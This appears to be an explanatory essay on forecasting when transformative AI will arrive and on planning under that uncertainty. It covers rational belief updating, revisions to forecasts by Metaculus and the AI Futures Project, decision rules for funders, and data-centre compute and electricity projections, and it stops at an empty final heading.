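*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. The paper didn't study AI timelines, but a forecaster who shifts her dates after every product launch and hardly moves them when a measurement contradicts her model would be making both mistakes.

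### How much movement is too much

A forecaster who expects next month's news to raise her probability from 40% to 50% already has a reason to say 50%. Her probability today should equal the average of the values it might take next month, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. She can still think a small fall is more likely than a rise, if the possible rise is large enough to balance it.

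*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this rule into a test that works even when nobody knows what the right belief was. It measures *movement* by summing the squared changes in a probability p, and *uncertainty* by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so her total movement should on average equal her initial uncertainty.

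Their simplest example is a forecaster who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both land heads. She starts at 25%, an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

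A forecaster shows excess movement when she changes her mind a lot without becoming more certain. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, raises it to 60% after an impressive release, drops back to 30% after a disappointing one, and keeps switching between the two. Each swing adds 0.09 (0.3²) to her total movement. Her initial uncertainty was 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), so after three swings her total of 0.27 is already more than a rational forecaster would move, on average, by the time the question is resolved.

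Three swings don't prove her irrational, since unusual runs of news happen. Augenblick and Rabin prove a bound that would let us reject rationality at the 95% level only if her movement passed about 2.5, or 28 swings. The bound is loose, and they think the true cutoff for a forecaster who starts at 50% is about half the proven one. Even so, the test works much better on many questions at once.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters answering nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors would also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question also tended to do so on others. Someone forecasting AI could run the same test on their short-range questions, though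 Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it until the total movement is at least 3.

A forecaster's estimates can move too much because she reads too much into new evidence or forgets what she knew before. The opposite faults make estimates move too little, but a single series with little movement can't reveal them, because a rational person can become nearly certain through many tiny steps.

### When a date passes

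The rule about averages applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, which can move later almost every year even if no one has made a mistake.

Ord's Forethought essay reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which gives a 28% chance that the AI it forecasts will arrive during the current presidential term. If that AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, a forecaster who has learned nothing else drops the 28% and divides each remaining share by 0.72.

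| Arrival | Early 2026 | If AI hasn't arrived by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | – |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later or never | 24% | 33% |

After three years of waiting, the median has moved about three years later, from 2030 to early 2033, although the original forecast contained no error. That forecast gave this outcome a 72% chance, so the move was more likely than not.

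The chance of arrival by January 2033 does follow the rule. It starts at 63%, with a 28% chance of rising to 100% before 2029 and a 72% chance of falling to 48.6%. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 63%.

Non-arrival is only weak evidence against a forecaster. Kokotajlo's curve gave arrival before 2029 a 28% chance, while a sceptic might have given it 5%. If there is no arrival before 2029, someone who trusted the two equally should reduce her weight on Kokotajlo's curve from 50% to 43%, because that outcome had a 72% chance on his curve and a 95% chance on the sceptic's. An arrival before 2029 would have raised her weight on his curve to 85%.

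In practice, she will know much more by 2029 than whether AI has arrived. For example, the 49% for the next four years might be the average of two equally likely cases: 80% if companies have automated coding by 2029, and 17% if they haven't. If she moved her estimate to 2033 without checking how far AI had come, she would ignore three years of evidence.

Her range may also get wider. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that another year of data should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the automated coder, but that the uncertainty could easily rise if timelines lengthened, because the probability would then spread over more years in the tail.

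### Two revision histories

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, has a long-running question about when "weakly general AI" will arrive.

| Date of forecast | Metaculus median | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

The median moved 16 months later in 11 months, but this may not reflect a large loss of confidence. If the chance of arrival in any given month stays constant, the median moves one month later for each month that passes without arrival, which accounts for 11 of the 16 months. The other five may be due to bad news about AI progress or a change in who was forecasting.

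Metaculus users have moved their forecasts much further than this in the past. A graph in Ord's essay shows their average forecast of the wait for AGI falling from about 50 years to about five within five years. Metaculus has separate questions about AGI and weakly general AI. On 4 September 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's post gave the AGI question's median as February 2033.

The AI Futures Project's dates moved the other way in the spring of 2026, for several reasons at once.

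| Update | Forecast | Changes other than new evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | METR's revised task set |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates overall | Two new ways of setting the requirement; forecasts now explicitly assume the fastest feasible progress |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028: 35–65% | A model the group had decided was wrong |

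In April the AI Futures Project added results for three new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. This threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings. At four months each, they account for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half change in his forecast. The true share is probably smaller, because the full model speeds up later doublings.

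He was right to lower the requirement if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he had expected from a system with its time horizon, because he had then learned that a shorter horizon was enough. But if it impressed him mainly because its horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice, since that horizon was already included in the trend. The published explanation gives only the system's "impressiveness", which fits either reading. A forecaster can guard against double counting by recording how far each change would have moved the date by itself.

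Augenblick and Rabin's method can be applied to Kokotajlo's successive estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027. According to the same reader, his estimate went from 25% to 23% in August. Another reader objected that this wasn't a meaningful change, and it is tiny by the squared measure, adding only 0.0004 to the total. A later move from 23% to 50% would add 0.073, about 180 times as much, and would raise Kokotajlo's uncertainty from 0.18 to 0.25. One series this short can't show an overreaction, and the group also clarified the question in August.

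A list of past dates is even harder to judge, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however jumpy, could come from a rational forecaster unless we know how uncertain she was. If she is rational, the squared movement of her mean date should, on average, equal the fall in her variance. If her standard deviation shrinks from eight years to seven, the variance falls by 15, so a typical move is √15, or almost four years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI dropped by some forty years between 2018 and 2020, which would be unremarkable if his first distribution had covered a century or more. Readers can check this only if forecasters publish their old ranges as well as their old medians.

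Ord, by contrast, gave 2038 as his median in March 2026 and repeated it in an August interview with Robert Wiblin. His distribution is so broad that five months of waiting should shift it by only a few months, too little to notice when rounding to a year, so the unchanged median isn't evidence of stubbornness.

### Turning a scenario's grade into a date

Most forecasts offer little to check before the milestone arrives, but a detailed scenario includes dozens of intermediate events with dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions in *AI 2027*. They first judged whether events were roughly following the path they had described. They then gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

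The estimate of the overall pace depended on how they averaged the 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about compute. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category, so that compute counted once, gave 58–66%. They preferred the lower figures, and settled on about 65%, because they thought compute forecasts were weaker evidence about the pace of AI than measures of ability were.

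We can convert each pace into a date with the same division Kokotajlo used for his 75%, counting from April 2025. *AI 2027* allows 1.75 years for companies to automate coding and 2.75 years for them to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually everything.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | Around the end of 2029 |
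| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves automated coding by almost a year.

This calculation assumes that the pace will stay the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect it to, because they thought growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would slow. After they adjusted for this with their own model, the date in the 65% row became mid-2028 to mid-2030. The adjusted date is no more reliable than that model, which they later rejected.

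It also assumes that the scenario has the right steps in the right order. If an automated coder needs some ability that *AI 2027* left out, AI could keep up with every benchmark prediction and the automated coder could still arrive late. Some of the scenario has already turned out differently. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the lead at zero to two months. It also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by August 2026, which apparently had not happened by then.

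A score can be close to the forecast even when progress is noticeably behind schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, called the prediction remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. If the prediction was for the end of August, AI had taken six months to make slightly less progress than the scenario expected in five, so its pace was less than 83% of the predicted pace.

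By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. This doesn't prove that progress had sped up since February, because the group had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the comparison. The starting point had changed too, because when the forecasters wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Part of the apparent delay on that measure comes from this earlier error.

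Lifland and colleagues' least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, and they later wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. In the discussion of the August update, one of them suggested that perhaps they should have left the measure out, since AI doesn't improve faster because more people have heard of it. Leaving it out would have given earlier dates. The argument is good, but it would have been more convincing before they knew the result. A reader said he trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression that interest was growing, and the forecasters agreed that others should too if they had no other evidence.

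### Setting signposts in advance

A *signpost* is an observation that a forecaster has agreed beforehand to treat as evidence, with a stated effect on her estimate. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an essay of the same name that had predicted AGI by 2027, grades the essay's main predictions and states what evidence would reverse each grade. For a timeline, a forecaster also needs to state how far each observation would move her estimate.

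An observation should move an estimate only if it is more likely in some futures than in others. Benchmark scores often don't meet this condition because, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes, some people who expect human-level AI to arrive late think benchmarks have little to do with it.

Coding uplift is more promising because it is closer to the definition of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's August medians are an uplift of 2x and a five-month doubling time for (uplift − 1), which together imply an uplift of about 6.3x by August 2027. A forecaster who gives an automated coder a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 might write down the following table. The second and third columns are her judgements, and the last two follow from them.

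| Uplift in August 2027 | Chance if the coder comes by end of 2028 | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4x | 15% | 55% | 39% | 15% |
| 4x to 8x | 45% | 35% | 39% | 46% |
| Above 8x | 40% | 10% | 22% | 73% |

The revised estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, average 40%, as they must to match her present estimate. If she had written down bigger rises and smaller falls, the average would have been above 40%, so she would have known that either her present estimate or one of her planned changes was wrong.

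A forecaster can also use the same reading to revise her median. An uplift of 3x in August 2027 would mean that (uplift − 1) had doubled once in twelve months. Reaching Kokotajlo's 20x would take another 3.2 doublings, and at that rate the coder would arrive in November 2030 instead of May 2028. If she trusted this reading and her earlier estimate of a five-month doubling time equally, she could use a value between them, such as 7.7 months, and move her median to September 2029.

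She also has to say whose measurement she will use. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4x. METR's study of developers had found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought its own result was too low. Mixing the two sources could create several false doublings or hide real ones. Repeating one survey is safer, because a steady bias largely cancels out of the growth rate. Revenue is easier to measure, but the AI Futures Project points out that it also depends on profit margins and on the amount of compute that companies devote to customers. Time horizons will be less useful here until METR has longer tasks.

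Signposts could also show which of two forecasters is closer to the truth. A reader of the August update noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not converged and asked which milestones would settle the disagreement. The reply discussed how to measure the gap and called the situation somewhat concerning, but didn't name a milestone. If the two filled in the table above separately, they would soon see whether they disagreed about the pace of uplift or about what would follow from it.

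One more entry belongs on the list, for a result so unexpected that the forecaster should doubt her model instead of just changing its inputs. The speed-up that the group inferred in November had less than a 4% chance on even its most aggressive August settings. Suppose she had been 70% confident in such a model, and thought a result like that 20% likely if the model was wrong. After seeing it, her confidence should fall to

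0.7 × 4% / (0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20%) = 32%.

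## How should one plan when the arrival date is this uncertain?

People who work on AI policy or safety have to choose projects now, even though how well each project does depends on when AI arrives. The standard way to compare them is by *expected value*. The planner estimates what a project would be worth in each possible future, multiplies each estimate by the probability of that future, and adds the results. If she plans only for the median date, she ignores every other date in her distribution.

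In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord uses writing a book as an example. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication, and another year or more for it to influence people. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years. Even if the book would then be worthless, its expected value is still about 80% of what it would be if he ignored AI timelines. After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

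Someone who expects AI sooner should deduct more from the book's value. If she gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, she should deduct half. But a person's best option is often several times better than her second best, so it would often remain the best even at half its value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be her best option about half the time after she allows for AI timelines.

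### Choosing between an early project and a late one

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. Project A is worth 3 if transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term and 1 otherwise. Project B takes years to build up, so it is worth V if AI arrives after the next term ends in January 2033, and nothing if AI arrives before then. Ord's split of Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution puts 28% on the current term and 37% on dates after the next one, so

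value of A = 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.56

value of B = 0.37 × V.

B is better if V is more than 1.56 / 0.37, or about 4.2. A funder who planned only for Kokotajlo's median, 2030, would value A at 1 and B at 0, so she would turn B down even if V were 100.

Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, and many other forecasters expect AI later than he does, so the funder should also try other distributions. The faster and slower ones below are invented.

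| Distribution | Current term | After the next term | Value of A | B is better if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 50% | 20% | 2.00 | 10 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 28% | 37% | 1.56 | 4.2 |
| Slower | 10% | 65% | 1.20 | 1.8 |

The choice of distribution matters only if V is between 1.8 and 10. If V is 20, the funder should choose B under all three distributions, and if V is 1.5, she should choose A. She should therefore estimate how good B is before she spends months improving her forecast.

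### Should most people work on short timelines?

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He thinks they should give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies. He suspects that people already working on AI safety focus on it too much, and may be betting on early arrival instead of just hedging against it. He thinks they underrate work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage charitable giving, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Growth like that is worth far more if AI arrives late than if it arrives next year.

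Ord wants the community as a whole to cover every plausible period, with each person specialising rather than dividing their time between early and late dates. He thinks someone who can achieve something now should do it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the leading reply under the essay. He agrees that distributions should be broad, but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks work does more good if timelines are short, because fewer people are preparing for those futures, they are more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. He expects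 work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI arrives late, and thinks the reverse is less true.

The difference in dates is probably the smaller part of this disagreement. A five-year project keeps 80% of its value under Ord's figures and 50% under Greenblatt's, a ratio of only 1.6, and some of that difference may come from their using different milestones.

The claim about transfer matters more. In the funder's example, A is worth 1 if AI arrives after the current term. If A were worth 2 in that case, its expected value would rise to 2.28, and B would be better only if V exceeded 6.2. Doubling A's value in the current term, from 3 to 6, would raise the threshold by a similar amount, to 6.5.

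Ord gives reasons to doubt that early work transfers so well. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may have its own supply of advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Work designed around today's companies and officials could lose much of its value by then. Some of the benefit would remain, because people who work on today's problems gain experience they can use later.

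In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether work aimed at short timelines does more good than work aimed at longer ones. They accept that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but point out that later arrival gives people time to gather resources. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027.

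Taylor and MacAskill also argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, which depends partly on when AI arrives. They compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize control, and late arrival makes it more likely that authoritarian governments will lead. Both estimate that the future is most valuable in the 2035 case. Taylor puts its value 29% above that of the 2027 case, and MacAskill puts it 54% above. Suppose the 2027 and 2035 cases are equally likely, and someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case. She should plan for 2027 instead only if she could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case.

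MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition, but that funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, they tentatively recommend aiming at dates ten or more years away, because that work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely when society has longer to prepare. This is the counterargument Greenblatt is most sympathetic to, though he doesn't currently accept it.

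They admit that they could easily have ranked the 2027 case first if they had made their estimates on a different day. But their advice to funders also rests on the difficulty of spending money quickly, which doesn't depend on those estimates.

### Dividing effort between dates

It makes sense for the community to prepare for several possible arrival dates because each extra researcher working on the same problem usually adds less than the one before. If each added the same amount, everyone should prepare for whichever date had the highest expected value.

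Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, worked out what this implies for AI safety. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, so the benefit of a little extra work is proportional to 1 divided by that total. He compared AI arriving "soon", within twenty years, with AI arriving "later", in the following fifty. The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later one, is

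(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work done on it by the time AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case, even though the researchers thought AI was much more likely to come later. People will have decades more to work on the later case, so each extra year of work on it counts for less.

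That model assumes that work today doesn't affect how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and keeps growing exponentially. If someone adds 1% to all the past work on a problem, the total will still be 1% higher when AI arrives, however late that is. This model replaces the second and third ratios with the ratio of the work each case has already received. The median guess was that the later case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models, and that an unusually good opportunity in either case would often beat a typical one in the other.

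These numbers shouldn't be reused, because they are eleven years old and came from guesses that varied enormously, but the logarithmic rule is still useful. Suppose AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term and a 37% chance of arriving after the next one. (For simplicity, this example ignores the term in between.) A group of 100 researchers must choose which case to prepare for, and success matters equally in both. If nobody else joins them, the rule divides them in proportion to the probabilities, with 43 on the early case and 57 on the late one. If 50 more researchers will join later, in time to help only with the late case, 65 of today's 100 should work on the early one. If 200 more will join, all 100 should work on the early case.

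So Ord and Greenblatt could both accept the rule and still disagree about how many people already work on each date, how many will join later, and whether slow projects are needed to recruit them. Ord says he isn't sure how the community divides its effort. An individual has an easier decision. Her work barely changes the totals, so she can choose whichever date she is best placed to help with.

### Do some policies suit every date?

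Some people would prefer a policy that works whenever AI arrives. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that a plan is too fragile if every new forecast changes it, and that a pause is worth demanding over a wide range of timelines. The leader also makes the good practical point that people who give up projects that would peak in 2029 spend months looking for something faster and often end up with something worse. The original project would have done some good before 2029 and might have had time to finish.

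But many decisions do depend on the date. It affects whether campaigners should concentrate on the current US administration, whether a student should start a doctorate, when philanthropists should spend their money, and whether research on today's AI systems will apply to the ones that matter.

Plans for a pause also depend on when AI arrives. If it is two years away, campaigners need a measure that present governments can adopt quickly. If it is fifteen years away, they have time to build a movement and negotiate a treaty with inspections. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence, but accepts that it could backfire by provoking opposition or allowing computing power to accumulate. More computing power can accumulate if the moratorium has to last for decades. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival, instead of a single strategy for both.

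### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners speak of *deep uncertainty* when people can't agree on the probabilities or on the right model. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for such cases called *robust decision making*. Analysts normally settle on a forecast and look for the plan that does best under it. With this method, an analyst starts with some possible plans and uses a computer to test them against a very large number of assumptions. She looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plans to deal with them, and tests them again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best for any one of them.

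An analyst can work out what probability would justify a decision before estimating the actual probability. Suppose that in the funder's example V is 6 and Project A is worth 1.56. Project B fails if AI arrives before 2033, so B is the better choice only if the probability of a later arrival is above 1.56 / 6, or 26%. The funder can then choose B without deciding whether the true probability is 37% or 60%, since both exceed 26%.

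In a separate discussion about imprecise probabilities, Greenblatt objected to a stricter rule that allows only actions that look good across a whole range of credences. He thinks following it would lower expected value, and that a range wide enough to include every plausible belief would rule out almost any action. Robust decision making avoids the worst of these problems because it accepts plans that fail in some futures. But an analyst still has to choose which futures to test and what counts as failure, and those choices can work like unstated probabilities. If she tested six arrival years before 2033 and 24 after it, and simply counted failures, B would look good mainly because of the years she picked.

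An *adaptive plan* sets out what to do now, what to monitor, and which readings will trigger further action. In another version of Ord's volcano example, the eruption might come within a year or not for ten. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan immediately. It should also start the earthworks now, in case the eruption comes late enough for them to be finished.

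A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Kokotajlo's August 2026 guesses are that coding uplift will be 20x when the automated coder arrives and that it doubles every five months. On those guesses, a government that waited for an uplift of 8x would have about seven months' warning, and one that acted at 4x would have 13. If uplift doubled every 3.5 months instead, the warnings would be five and nine months. A government that needs a year to pass a law and staff an agency would be ready in only one of these four cases. If a task will take longer than the likely warning, the government should start it before uplift reaches the trigger.

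A government can also pay for the ability to expand its preparations later. Suppose a full programme of emergency preparation costs 10 and is worth 30 if AI arrives within five years, which has a 30% chance. Its expected value is 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1, so the government shouldn't start it now. But it could instead spend 1 on a small team that could expand quickly. Suppose that after a year, there is a 40% chance that new evidence has raised the probability of arrival to 60%, and a 60% chance that the evidence has lowered it to 10%. If the probability rises, the government runs the full programme and expects to gain 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8. If it falls, the government stops. The expected value of the small team, after subtracting its cost, is therefore 0.4 × 8 − 1 = 2.2.

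If the government instead simply waited a year, it would save the team's cost of 1 but have no team to expand when the evidence arrived. The team's value also depends on getting the evidence in time. If bad news comes too late to act on in half of cases, the team's net value is only 0.6, and if it comes in time in less than about 31% of cases, the team isn't worth its cost.

Another drawback of flexibility is that many of the slow projects Ord favours need years of commitment. A researcher who reconsiders her career every six months is unlikely to found a new field. Money is easier to redirect, but a funder who saves it may find few good ways to spend it if AI arrives early.

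### Minimising regret

*Minimax regret* is another rule that doesn't need probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best available plan would have achieved, and the rule picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table shows the results for the funder's projects, again with V equal to 6, assuming she can divide her money between them.

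| Plan | Regret: current term | Regret: next term | Regret: later | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.56 |
| All on B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 3/8 on A, 5/8 on B | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.97 |

Minimax regret selects the mixed plan whatever the probabilities are. With the probabilities used here, the mixture has 11% less expected value than B alone, which may seem reasonable for some protection against early arrival. But if arrival had a 50% chance of coming in the current term, 45% in the next and only 5% later, A would have an expected value of 2.0 and the mixture 0.94. The funder would then give up more than half the expected value to avoid a large regret in a future that is only 5% likely.

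She could weight each regret by its probability, but the plan with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the highest expected value, because the best possible result in each future doesn't depend on which plan she picks.

Ord objects to letting the emotion of regret guide planning. People imagine spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, and they avoid such projects because they would feel like a "chump". But a decision can be right even if it turns out badly. Ord would regret writing his book if AI arrived before it could have an effect, but there is a four in five chance that AI won't arrive that early.

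In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that fear of regret was discouraging people from preparing for early arrival. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, in most of the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. Ord thinks the same fear now discourages slow projects. What people fear regretting seems to depend more on what those around them would consider foolish than on which work is most useful.

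Expected value is the better rule for the final choice, but it is only as good as the planner's estimates. She may have made up V and overlooked a way for the project to fail. Testing the plan against many futures is a good way to find such mistakes. If early arrival could cause irreversible harm, she should count that harm in full in the calculation, which may justify a large hedge without appeal to regret.

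### What "we don't know" allows

Ord argues that the uncertainty about when AI will arrive probably won't be resolved until it is almost here. By then it will be too late for most careful responses, so a government that waits for better evidence is in effect choosing to rely on hasty ones.

Greater uncertainty can also be a reason to act sooner. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of ten years, but one has an 80% interval of 6 to 17 years and the other has one of 3 to 33. The second forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, while the first gives it only about 0.1% if their curves have similar shapes. The minister therefore has more reason to prepare for the next three years if she believes the second forecaster.

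A minister may pick whichever date suits her because experts consider it credible. If she doesn't want to spend money, she can assume that AI will arrive after 2033, though Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution gives a 63% chance that it arrives sooner. Early dates can also be convenient. One reader of Ord's essay complained that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing ahead, arguing that this lets them work on safety at the frontier. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a company that plans only for the current term ignores a 72% chance that AI will arrive later or never. Anyone who accepts that distribution needs to have some measures ready for 2028 and others under way for 2035.

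## Which planning decisions can rest on compute forecasts?

A minister who needs some measures ready for 2028 and others under way for 2035 may well start from a compute forecast, because computing power is one of the most measurable parts of AI progress. She could use the forecast to plan for the computing itself, which needs electricity and, under some laws, supervision. She could also use it to infer what AI will be able to do.

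A compute forecast can be good enough for an energy ministry planning a power line but nearly useless for predicting when AI will automate research. That prediction also depends on uncertain steps that planning a power line doesn't require, including a guess at how much computing automating research needs.

### How far ahead anyone can see

To forecast compute over the next two or three years, forecasters can look at what companies are already building. Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images and public permits. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a large site due to open within a year should already be visible.

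Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, used by Anthropic and Amazon, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. About 80% of these power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Fairwater means roughly 1,600 to 3,200 MW if Microsoft keeps to its plan. That range is far narrower than the one between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors, which differ by thirteen powers of ten.

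Two data center projects offer a small test of how well such projections hold up. In November 2025, the blog post *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* cited Epoch's projection that Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion site would reach full capacity between late 2027 and early 2028. A year later, the projected dates were the second quarter of 2028 for Fairwater's Wisconsin site and some time in 2028 for Hyperion. A delay of a few months would hardly affect a forecast of AI's arrival, but it might matter to the local utility.

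The five largest planned sites are all due by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started. For later years, a forecaster has to extend a growth rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If one forecaster expects 2x a year from now on and another expects 3x, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.25 after two years and 7.6 after five. Evidence from building sites and chip orders can partly settle the two-year disagreement, but almost no such evidence exists yet for 2031.

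### Electricity

In April 2025, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published *Energy demand from AI*. In its central case, data centres would use around 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, just under 3% of the world's total. Three other cases, called Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, varied the efficiency of hardware and software, the uptake of AI and the severity of energy supply bottlenecks.

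Capacity's *AI data centres could triple electricity consumption by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) covered the agency's updated outlook in April 2026. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, in line with the projections, and the projection for 2030 barely changed, to 950 TWh. This is encouraging, but it is only one year, and many of the data centres that opened in 2025 must have been under construction when the agency published its first report.

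The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption in 2025 at 485 TWh, so reaching 950 TWh by 2030 requires growth of about 14% a year. If growth stayed at 17%, the total would be about 1,060 TWh. The projection assumes a sharper slowdown for data centres built for AI. Their electricity use grew 50% in 2025, but it is projected to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. The IEA expects slower growth partly because of shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and the memory used in AI chips. It thinks these shortages make the fastest near-term growth scenarios less likely, but that demand could exceed the projection after 2030 if investment relieves them.

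A planner can't predict electricity demand by multiplying today's use by forecast compute growth. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses, such as AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

A utility also can't use an accurate world total to predict electricity demand in its own area. If Fairwater ran at full capacity all year, and cooling and other equipment added 20%, it would use about 24 TWh. That is 2.5% of the projected world total for 2030, but it is more than three times what San Diego uses, all in one place. If Microsoft cancelled the site, the world projection would still look accurate, but the local utility could be left with power lines nobody needed. Developers also tend to ask for larger grid connections than they use at first, and some proposed data centres will never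 be built. Satellite images of American projects that would burn gas on site show that only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building.

A utility's main difficulty is that a data centre takes two or three years to build and much of the energy system takes longer, so it has to commit to some projects before work starts on the data centres that will use them. It can reasonably build for sites already under construction, but for a power station that will run for decades, it should want a customer's contract as well as a forecast. The IEA also recommends better management of the queue for connections, charges that share the cost of upgrades fairly, and quicker connections for data centres that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. These measures would help whether computing grows quickly or slowly.

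### When the money changes

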